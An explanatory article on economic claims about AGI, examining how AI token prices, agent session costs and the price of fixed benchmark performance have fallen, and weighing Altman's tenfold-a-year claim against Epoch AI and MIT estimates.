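# Economic claims about AGI: abundance, compute scaling and the falling cost of AI tokens

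## Tokens, compute and the chain of claims about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, calls AGI "a weakly defined term" in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay on the economics of AI, and uses it to mean a system that can handle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Working in many fields is a lower bar than doing most cognitive work, and the difference affects growth forecasts, which depend on how much human work AI can take over.

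Altman and the leaders of other AI companies argue that AI is getting cheaper very fast and that more computing power reliably makes it more capable. They conclude that AGI will give the world an enormous supply of cheap cognitive work, which will make economies grow much faster and leave nearly everyone richer. The evidence for these claims comes in units that are easy to mix up. One accurate figure for "the cost of AI" can fall tenfold a year while another rises.

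### Tokens, training and inference

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. In English, a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a 75,000-word novel is roughly 100,000 tokens. Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a million tokens at one company is not exactly the same amount of text as a million at another.

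Training is the process of setting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running it over huge amounts of text and practice problems. Inference is running the finished model for a user. Both use compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes two FLOP per active parameter per token. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gives figures for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights: 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and 37 billion parameters active during inference. By this rule, each token takes about 74 billion FLOP, so the training run used as much compute as processing about 45 trillion tokens. The developer pays for training once, before the first sale, and for inference with every request. In the long run, token prices have to cover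 both.

### How a bill adds up

Providers charge different rates for different kinds of tokens. Input tokens are everything sent to the model, including the question, any documents and earlier conversation. Output tokens are what the model generates, and they cost more because the model produces them one at a time but can process input in bulk. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens before the visible answer. These are hidden from the user, but OpenAI charges for them as output. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and its sample usage record has 1,186 output tokens, of which the user would see 162. Cached tokens are input that the provider recently processed and stored, and reading them again costs a small fraction of the normal rate.

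Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, write the bill for Anthropic's models as a sum of four products:

bill = (new input × input rate) + (cache writes × write rate) + (cache reads × read rate) + (output × output rate)

The rates below come from Anthropic's *Pricing* as of December 2026, for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company suggests for most everyday coding and office work. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) puts the median conversational request at 750 to 1,050 input tokens and 80 to 105 output tokens. For the chat answer, the table rounds these to 1,000 and 100 and adds another 1,000 tokens for hidden reasoning.

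The second bill is for an agent, a model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a file search or a test run, takes in the result and makes the next call, often dozens of times. *TraceLab* (2026) studies real sessions with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. *TokTier* (2026) gives totals for the TraceLab data, which covers 4,265 sessions by 43 developers. Dividing those totals by the number of sessions gives an average of 84 model calls per session and the token counts shown here.

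| Kind of token | Rate per million | Chat answer | Cost | Agent session | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input, not cached | $4.00 | 1,000 | $0.004 | 0 | $0 |
| Written to cache | $5.00 | 0 | $0 | 550,000 | $2.75 |
| Read from cache | $0.20 | 0 | $0 | 12,300,000 | $2.46 |
| Output, with reasoning | $20.00 | 1,100 | $0.022 | 44,000 | $0.88 |
| Total | | 2,100 | $0.026 | 12,894,000 | $6.09 |

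The agent session takes about 6,000 times as many tokens as the chat answer and costs about 230 times as much. Nearly all of those tokens are input, because a model keeps no memory between calls and the agent's software has to resend the whole history each time. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 160,000 tokens long after 80 steps, but the software has sent a total of 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 80) = 6.48 million tokens. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total.

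Without caching, the same session would cost $52.28. Caching therefore saves 88%, close to the 88.6% in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study in which 99.3% of Claude's input came from the cache. But caches expire, and in the TraceLab data the cached share of a step's input drops from 96% after a pause of under a minute to 17% after more than an hour. The median Claude Code step has about 126,000 cached tokens, which cost 2.5 cents to read at the Opus rate and 63 cents to write again if the cache has expired.

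The longest sessions pull up an average like this, and many agent jobs are far smaller. In Anthropic's worked example, an hour of coding with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58, or $0.43 with caching, including 8 cents for running time. The recorded average has more than 250 times as much input, though those sessions weren't limited to an hour.

Buyers also can't know in advance what a task will cost. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used up to 30 times as many tokens. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while the agents in the more expensive runs opened and edited the same files repeatedly. The models' advance estimates of their own token use correlated only weakly with the real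 figures (0.39 at best) and were nearly always too low.

Ordinary requests have grown too. *State of AI* (2026) examines traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The study reports that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens at the start of its data to over 6,000 in late 2025.

### Three meanings of "price"

The list price is what a provider charges per million tokens for a named model. It is the easiest figure to look up and the least informative. It varies even for a single model. A million output tokens from Opus 5.5 cost $20 at the standard rate, $10 for work that can wait and $40 in a faster mode. Prices vary far more across one company's range. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list of late November 2026, runs from $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna to $10 for GPT-6 Astra.

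The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which anyone sells a given level of performance at a given date. To track it, a researcher picks a score on some test, finds the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date, and multiplies the tokens that model uses by what they cost. Frontier cost is the cost of running the best current model on a task, counting every token. An invented example shows how far the three can drift apart in one year:

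| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| List price of the best model, per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Cheapest way to do the task as well as year 1's best model | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Cost of the task on the best current model | $1.00 | $10.00 |

In year 1 the best model needs 100,000 tokens for the task, at $10 per million, so the task costs $1. A year later a small new model does it equally well with the same number of tokens at $1 per million, or 10 cents. The new best model costs $5 per million tokens, but it produces a better result by reasoning at length and checking its work, which takes 2 million tokens and costs $10. The list price of the best model has halved and the fixed-capability price has fallen tenfold, while frontier cost has risen tenfold.

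*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, while the cost of running the record-setting models rose three- to eighteenfold a year.

List prices also mislead when a buyer compares two models on the same day. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on identical problems. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with showing that the listed and actual prices of reasoning models can diverge, and the subtitle of Chen's paper refers to cheaper models that "end up costing more". OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra, its most expensive flagship model, as saving money per task because it needs fewer tokens and retries. OpenAI has an interest in selling the model, but its claim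 has some outside support. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a finding by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on coding tasks at less than half the cost per task. A cut in list price, such as the one from $10 to $8 per million input tokens in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, likewise makes a job cheaper only if the new model doesn't use many more tokens on it.

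### Turning a total fall into a yearly factor

Claims about falling prices cover different spans of time, so comparing them requires converting each to a yearly rate. If a price falls by a total factor F over t years, the yearly factor is F^(1/t). A 1,000-fold fall in three years is tenfold a year, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000; dividing 1,000 by three gives a wrong and much larger number. The same fall in eighteen months would be a hundredfold a year. Moore's law, in the version with a doubling every 18 months, works out at about 1.6-fold a year, while a price that falls tenfold a year halves about every three and a half months. Percentages make large falls look similar. A tenfold fall is 90% and a thousandfold fall is 99.9%, but at tenfold a year the larger fall takes two years longer.

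The estimated rate of decline depends on which models and dates are compared. Du's headline figure is a 600-fold fall, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or 3.9-fold a year. Extending the period to March 2026, with $0.10 still the reference price, lowers the rate to 3.0-fold a year. Du's fitted trend for budget models alone, a halving every 1.1 years, is only 1.9-fold a year. The headline figure makes the decline look steeper because it compares the top model of 2020 with a budget model of 2025. The fitted trend makes it look flatter because Du assigns models to tiers by price, so part of any steep fall appears as models moving into a lower tier rather than as a price decline within a tier.

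Short windows are worse. A price that halves in one month has an annual factor of 4,096, which describes that month and nothing else.

### The argument in five links

The case for abundance depends on all five claims in the chain being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about a third.

The later claims in the chain use two standard economic measures. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a year. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists calculate its growth as the part of output growth left over after accounting for growth in labour and capital. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, with a weight of one third on capital and two thirds on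 labour. The extra inputs account for 1.67 percentage points of output growth, and TFP for the other 1.33.

1. AI gets cheaper. Altman puts the fall at about tenfold a year for a given level of AI. The doubts concern the best models: Gundlach and colleagues find the cost of using them rising, and Du finds almost no steady trend in flagship list prices.

2. More compute buys more capability. In Altman's version a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources behind it, so that each equal step up costs a fixed multiple of the one before. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects diminishing returns and doubts that scale alone will lead to AGI.

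3. Cheap capability becomes a vast supply of cognitive work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Altman a million software agents with the skills of a junior engineer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think organisations will absorb AI slowly, however capable it is. Price comes into this link as well. Work that only a frontier model can do, at $1,000 a task, would take three years of tenfold falls to reach $1, and until then the low price of older capabilities is no help with it.

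4. That work raises output sharply. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have argued that AI able to replace most human labour could speed up growth about tenfold. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, expects only a small gain in TFP over a decade.

5. The gains reach everyone. Altman thinks that driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible could do much of this, and he floats giving every person a "compute budget". The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have warned that AI could leave many workers worse off unless governments redistribute the gains. Altman himself isn't sure of this link: he writes that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and that fixing it may take early intervention.

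## Sam Altman's claim that AI gets ten times cheaper every year

The second of Altman's *Three Observations* is that the "cost to use a given level of AI falls about 10x every 12 months". He adds that people use much more AI as a result. His claim is about the price of a fixed level of capability, so a rise in the cost of the best models wouldn't contradict it.

Altman calls this yearly tenfold fall in price "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law, which he describes as a doubling every 18 months. Over five years, that doubling gives a tenfold improvement, while a price falling tenfold a year would fall 100,000-fold.

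### The 150-fold example

As his one piece of evidence, Altman writes that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. This is easy to check against a table of past prices published in March 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The table gives a single price per million tokens for each model, combining the input and output rates.

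| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | Fall since GPT-4 | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 5-fold | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.26 | 144-fold | 42 |

The drop to GPT-4o was fivefold. Altman's figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and much cheaper model that OpenAI released two months later.

Whether mini offered the same "level of AI" as the original GPT-4 depends on the test. In Epoch's data, mini beat GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and did at least as well on PhD-level science questions. But Epoch does not list it among the models that matched GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. Mini was a fair substitute for GPT-4 in many uses, though not all.

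Altman's example also doesn't match his tenfold rule. A 150-fold fall in 16 months is 150^(12/16), or about 43-fold a year. At tenfold a year, the price would have fallen only about 22-fold in that time. The price therefore fell much faster than the rule if Altman meant GPT-4o mini, and more slowly if he meant GPT-4o.

Altman's tenfold-a-year rule is more accurate than the example he gives for it. In May 2024, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4 on MMLU was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19. That is a 17-fold fall in 14 months, or about elevenfold a year. By the month of Altman's essay, Gemini 2.0 Flash had cut the price to $0.18, which makes the rate since GPT-4 about 17-fold a year.

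### LLMflation

Three months before Altman's essay, Appenzeller (2024) estimated in *Welcome to LLMflation* that AI prices were falling tenfold a year. Guido Appenzeller works at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and he uses "LLMflation" to mean growth in the number of tokens a buyer gets for the same money. For each month, he found the cheapest model that scored at least 42 on MMLU. In November 2021, only GPT-3 met that threshold, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, met it at $0.06, a thousandfold fall in price.

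A score of 42 is low, since guessing among four options scores about 25. Appenzeller therefore also tried a threshold of 83, which no model had reached before GPT-4. The price at that level fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or twelvefold a year. The main strength of his estimate is that the two thresholds give similar rates.

The annual rate depends heavily on the starting date, however. Appenzeller counts from the month when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public. Du dates the same $60 price to June 2020, and from then the thousandfold fall works out at only 4.8-fold a year. Appenzeller acknowledges that he considered models from only three developers, and that some of the MMLU scores came from tests in which the model first saw worked examples. He also thought the decline might slow.

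### Epoch's 2025 series

Epoch's March 2025 study used six benchmarks instead of one. Besides MMLU and Chatbot Arena, it covered GPQA Diamond (PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology), HumanEval (short programming exercises) and two sets of competition maths problems, MATH-500 and MATH level 5. For each benchmark, Epoch took an older model's score as the threshold, listed the models that set a new low price for reaching it, and fitted a trend to those prices.

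Epoch's estimates of how fast prices fell ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year. The estimate for GPT-4's level of performance on GPQA Diamond was 40-fold, but it depends on how the trend line was fitted. The actual price fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch's fitted line gives a faster decline because it starts higher, at $53, and ends lower, at $0.08.

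The top of the range is much less certain. The steepest series in the science data tracks the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and includes four models. Epoch's fitted price fell from $11.09 to $0.21 in seven months, a factor of about 53, which is equivalent to near 900-fold over a year. The actual prices, $7.50 and $0.12, would give an annual rate of over 1,100-fold. The last of the four models is Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. Without it, the series would end with Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18 in February 2025, and the rate from first price to last would be about 160-fold a year. The slow end of the range is better supported. On HumanEval, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo fell 27-fold in 18 months, or ninefold a year.

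Another widely quoted number has the same kind of problem. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold in about two years, from $20 per million tokens to $0.07. Both prices appear in Epoch's table with the same dates, so this is hardly separate evidence. The table also lists GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 in March 2023, just over three months after the $20 price, so one release by one company accounts for a factor of ten. Counting from that release, the price fell about eightfold a year instead of about 21-fold.

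Epoch noted that the fastest price drops were all from the most recent year, and that it was "less clear that those will persist". In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a speaker presenting the findings said the range was very wide and the course of the trend unclear. By December 2025 Epoch was using looser wording. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025 and stresses that the declines were unequal across tasks. Its short summary omits the 900-fold figure. These statements don't retract the figure of "up to 900-fold a year", but it comes from the part of the study that Epoch trusted least.

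### The 2026 estimate of thirteenfold a year

Epoch revisited the question in September 2026 with better data. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) put the fall in price at 47% a quarter, which compounds to 13-fold a year. Their article summarises a longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), by David Roodman and Luke Emberson.

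The main improvement is in what they count. The 2025 series used the price per token. The new one uses the cost per question, including every token the model spends on it, so a model that is cheap per token but reasons at great length gets no unfair advantage. The five benchmarks, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists them, are:

- OTIS Mock AIME, a practice maths competition
- FrontierMath, levels 1 to 3, a set of much harder maths problems
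- GPQA Diamond
- Chess Puzzles
- Mystery Game Puzzles

For each score and each date since 2023, the researchers found the cheapest model that could reach that score. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in maths and seven- to tenfold in the games.

The main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for guessing, which means 81.25% of answers were correct. OpenAI's o3 reached it in January 2025 at an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. That is over 80-fold a year, much faster than the average rate of 13-fold, which would have cut the price about 47-fold in 18 months.

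Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, which helps to explain the gap. At first the price falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later it is falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. The researchers suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium until competitors catch up, though they haven't tested this. According to Pplware, the early fall was faster than the later one in three of the five benchmarks.

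This pattern also helps explain the 2025 results, because a price series that covers only the first few months of a new capability captures the steepest part of its decline. Altman's figure of tenfold a year is roughly right as an average over old and new capabilities, but a buyer waiting for a two-year-old capability to get cheaper should expect about half that.

The new estimate is higher than the five- to tenfold that Gundlach and colleagues found using a different method and an earlier period. Neither figure is precise, because there are only three years of data and several reasonable ways to average them. Roodman and Bye say theirs shouldn't be read as exact. They also say the rate seems to go back to November 2021, but their evidence for the earlier years is coarser.

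### Comparison with earlier technologies

Roodman and Bye's title claims that no other transformative technology has become cheaper as fast as AI. Pplware reports the yearly factors in this table, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Technology | Period | Yearly price fall | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a given benchmark score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 11 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 3.8 years |
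| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 5.6 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 16 years |
| Household electricity in the US | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 47 years |

Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing. They are comparing logarithms, so this means the price of sequencing took about four years to fall by the same factor as the price of AI falls in one. On the same scale, the price of AI is falling six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of batteries and 54 times faster than that of electricity.

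The gap is too large for small corrections to close, but the comparison favors AI in a few ways. The AI series covers three years and the others cover 24 to 81, so the older technologies' averages include slow periods that AI hasn't had time to go through. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the computing series stops in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973. The goods also differ. A kilowatt-hour was the same product in 1973 as in 1892, and it was what households actually bought, whereas nobody buys a score on GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Emberson acknowledge that the other series track market prices of fairly uniform products, while theirs combines varied services that keep changing.

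### What the measurements miss

**Longer outputs.** The a16z and 2025 Epoch figures are prices per token, so they overstate the savings if newer models write more. On tests, though, the 2026 series counts all tokens and still finds a 13-fold fall. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* (2025), which also measures the full cost of a task, finds a halving about every two months, or a 64-fold fall a year. One weakness is that it takes prices from runs in the summer of 2025 and assigns them back to each model's release date. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a consultancy's blog post from August 2026, finds a fall of about thirtyfold in a year using another set of costs per task.

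A commenter under Roodman and Bye's article, who goes by Mira, makes a better version of the objection, arguing that real, open-ended jobs also involve retries, checking and a person who approves the result. Mira expects the cost of a finished and checked job to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. That seems likely, because the person's time doesn't get cheaper. If a task costs $1 in tokens and $5 in checking, a 13-fold fall in the token price reduces the total from $6 to about $5.08.

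**Benchmark contamination.** A small model trained on test questions, or on very similar material, can reach the threshold cheaply without being as capable as the older model in other respects. Appenzeller admits this is easy with MMLU, and Roodman and Emberson list it as a risk in their own data. It may have affected their results. Prices fell about twice as fast in maths, which developers work hard to improve, as in chess and mystery games, which they have less reason to target. But real progress in maths would produce the same pattern. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, an opinion piece, concludes that tuning for benchmarks can't explain the whole decline.

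**Prices below cost.** All these studies measure what buyers pay. Nils Lehr, another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, suspects that much of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss with investors' money. But a subsidy that stayed at the same share of costs wouldn't affect the rate of decline, and a growing one would have to grow enormously to explain much of it. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. If companies went from charging their full costs to charging a tenth of them over that time, costs would still have fallen about 220-fold, or sixfold a year.

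Profit margins can also distort the trend. If the first seller of a new capability charges far more than it costs to run, part of the later fall in price is that margin shrinking. Open-weight models are a useful check, since any company can host them and competition should keep their prices close to running costs. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference* finds that prices of open-licence models have fallen markedly more slowly than prices overall, and more evenly across levels of quality. The same post suggests that the sharp drops around May 2024 may have come from cheap open models forcing other developers to cut prices. Some of the measured fall therefore comes from competition rather than technology. Buyers save money either way, but sellers can't keep cutting prices this way once their margins are gone.

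**Changing models and tests.** Each price series follows whichever model is cheapest at the moment. Real customers don't switch as soon as a better deal appears, and Roodman and Emberson note that they save less as a result. The two Epoch studies also use different tests, with only GPQA Diamond in both, so comparing the earlier "9 to 900" with the later 13 shows little about whether the decline has slowed.

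Customers also move up to better models. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), sums up the trend as "smarter and cheaper", but many buyers pay for smarter models rather than choose cheaper ones. Appenzeller noted in 2024 that o1, then OpenAI's leading model, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 had cost three years before.

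## The MIT study of benchmark costs and why prices fall

How long AI prices can keep falling depends on how much of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins and how much from better chips and methods. Gundlach and colleagues in MIT's FutureTech research group tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*, released in November 2025 and revised in March 2026.

### The data and the regression

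Providers rarely keep old prices on display, so the team recovered them from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis's website, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They used the cheapest host's price for each model. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI's data on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond; OTIS Mock AIME, a practice maths competition; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They then multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of running each model on a full benchmark.

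A model whose price changed counts as a new data point each time. GPQA Diamond has 138 points from 93 models, but SWE-bench Verified has only 21 from 19 models, too few to support much. For each benchmark the team fitted this equation:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time + error

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)). It stretches the top of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. The key number is c, the yearly change in log cost among models with equal scores. If c is −1.67, the cost of a given score falls by a factor of 5.3 (e^1.67) each year.

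The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. The remaining models form the price-performance frontier. This table gives the yearly fall in cost at a given score, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Sample | All licences | Open-weight only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) |
| GPQA Diamond | Every model | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) |
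| Mock AIME | Frontier | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| Mock AIME | Every model | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Frontier | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models |
| SWE-bench Verified | Every model | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) | too few models |

The headline range of five- to tenfold a year is rounded from the frontier rows. A factor below 1 means a rise in cost, so the software result is compatible with no fall at all, as the team acknowledges. The falls are much smaller without the frontier filter. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers build many models for speed or for skills that these tests don't measure. That's plausible, but it means the headline range describes the fall in price for a buyer who always picks the best-value model on one particular test.

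The rate also varies with the level of performance. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Roodman and Bye later found the same pattern in their own data, with the newest capabilities getting cheaper fastest.

### Why the estimate is lower than Epoch's

The median price fall in Epoch's 2025 study was 50-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figure. They count every token a model uses, they start in April 2024, after the first rush of price cuts, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

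Epoch's checks weaken the first two reasons. When Epoch compared six of its per-token trends with the full cost of running the tests, the declines were similar. In the pair that differed most, one rate was 200-fold a year and the other 400-fold. When Epoch dropped data before 2024, its median rate rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, so a late start should have raised the MIT estimate. Counting tokens probably still explains some of the difference between the Epoch and MIT estimates, because Epoch left reasoning models out of its price series and the MIT sample includes them.

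Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what each method averages. Several of Epoch's series cover only the first months of a new capability, when prices fall steeply. The MIT regression pools high and low scores, but its 31-fold rate for the top band alone isn't far from Epoch's median.

### How much progress comes from spending more

The study's other headline figure, the three- to 18-fold yearly rise in the cost of record-setting models, is based on only seven such models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other tests. OpenAI's o3 is an extreme case from outside these tests. Its high-effort setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

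To see how much of the improvement in scores went along with higher spending, the team measured the trend twice, once ignoring cost and once holding it fixed. For frontier models on GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed lowers the trend by about half, from 1.30 logits a year to 0.68. Starting from 50%, a score would reach 79% after a year at the higher rate and 66% at the lower one. Spending mattered much less on the other tests. On Mock AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to test matched what a $1.00 model had scored about three months earlier.

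The finding that half of GPQA progress is associated with higher spending applies to the price-performance frontier, which includes cheap models as well as the best ones. Among the seven models that set records, the trend is 1.00 logits a year whether or not cost is held fixed. Seven models are too few to be conclusive, but the study doesn't establish that half of the progress in record scores came from higher spending.

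### Splitting the fall into three causes

Competition should keep the prices of open-weight models close to running costs, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the open-weight trend as the technical part of the fall in prices. They attribute the faster decline among all models to shrinking margins. They then subtract the effect of better chips from the open-weight trend and call the remainder algorithmic progress, which includes better training data and smaller models as well as new methods.

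On GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold yearly fall is the product of factors of about 1.15 for competition, 1.43 for hardware and 3.2 for algorithms. On Mock AIME, the factors are 2.5, 1.43 and 3.3. The two algorithm figures are the basis for the estimate that algorithms make inference about three times cheaper each year.

The team makes a small error in the hardware step. It assumes that chip costs fall by 30% a year, and so divides by 1.43. But the Epoch AI trend it relies on is that chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, so it should divide by 1.3, which would raise the algorithmic figure to about 3.5. Using Epoch AI's more recent estimate, a 49% yearly gain in cost-effectiveness since 2023, brings the figure back to 3.1.

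But hardware improves in yearly jumps as new chips arrive, as Chen, Patel and Nishball point out in *InferenceMAX* (2025), so a smooth trend fits a 19-month period badly. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. If hosts had run only new chips, the algorithmic figure would drop to 2.4, but they also run older ones, so the right correction is probably smaller. Raw computing speed may also understate how much new chips improve inference, which depends on memory and links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

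The assumption that open-weight prices follow costs is harder to check. A commenter on *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference*, an earlier version of the work, objected that hosts may set prices for customers who want fast answers, and that small hosts may charge extra to signal quality. The team replied that using the cheapest host's price should limit the first problem, and that they knew of no data that would settle the second. A constant markup wouldn't affect the trend.

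A bigger problem is that closed models might get cheaper faster because OpenAI or Google may have methods that open-weight developers lack. In that case, some of what the study counts as competition is algorithmic progress. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking margins had driven the price drops in its 2025 data. The study could also err in the other direction. If open-weight developers were catching up with the leaders during the study, their prices at a given score would fall faster than the underlying technology improved. Estimates of their lag have shrunk from about a year in 2024 to an average of four months in 2026 on Epoch AI's index, although the two figures come from different measures.

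The choice of models affects the estimates more than any of this. Across all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, costs fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the gain from hardware alone, which would mean that algorithms got worse. Even with the frontier filter, the 90% interval for algorithmic progress runs from 1.5- to 6.8-fold a year. In the earlier version, the team avoided the hardware problem by comparing the costs of old and new models on the same day, and got estimates from threefold to twelvefold depending on the method.

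Gundlach and colleagues also cite an experimental study by Saad-Falcon and others that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant, which is only about 1.8-fold a year. Threefold a year is a reasonable central guess, with a wide margin on both sides.

If margins stopped shrinking and the other two causes continued, prices would fall about 4.6-fold a year, the rate for open-weight models. A thousandfold fall would then take four and a half years, rather than the three implied by Altman's rule.

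### How inference gets cheaper

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory and calculate with them. The cost of an answer therefore depends on three things, all of which developers have worked on: how many parameters are active, how cheaply the host can process each one, and how many tokens the answer takes.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Parts of its network consist of many small blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. The host still has to hold all the parameters in memory, and moving data between experts adds overhead. In the MIT data, mixture-of-experts models make up much of the open-weight frontier at moderate and high cost, while "dense" models, which don't use experts, remain better value at the lowest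 accuracy. The MIT team suggests that experts stop being useful below a certain size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay whose author disclaims expertise in the field, estimates a two- to threefold efficiency gain in training.

Distillation makes the whole model smaller. A developer runs a large model on many problems, saves its answers and often its reasoning, and trains a small model to reproduce them. Because the small model learns from worked solutions, it needs far less training to reach the same level than it would alone. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

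The sceptical essay attributes most of the MIT study's threefold yearly gain to distillation. Nobody has measured distillation's share, but the explanation fits the pattern of prices, since small models trained on a new frontier model's outputs soon follow its release. Distillation also makes cheap models depend on expensive ones, so if companies stopped paying for better frontier models, there would be less to distil into small ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that models below a certain size probably cannot be good general agents.

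Batching, in which several users share each pass through the model, lowers the cost per parameter because chips calculate far faster than they fetch data. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's account of the hardware, a chip built to do two or three hundred operations per byte it loads does only one or two when it serves few users. Suppose a model has 40 billion parameters of one byte each and the chip reads four trillion bytes a second. One pass through the model takes a hundredth of a second, so a single user gets 100 tokens a second. If 50 users share each pass, the chip produces almost 5,000 tokens a second at little extra cost.

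The saving from larger batches is limited because each conversation has its own stored data to load, and a large enough batch eventually fills the chip's arithmetic capacity. Bigger batches also make each user wait longer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off and calculates the fastest output a host can offer at each cost per token. Hosts can therefore justify different prices for the same model on the same chips, depending on how fast they serve it.

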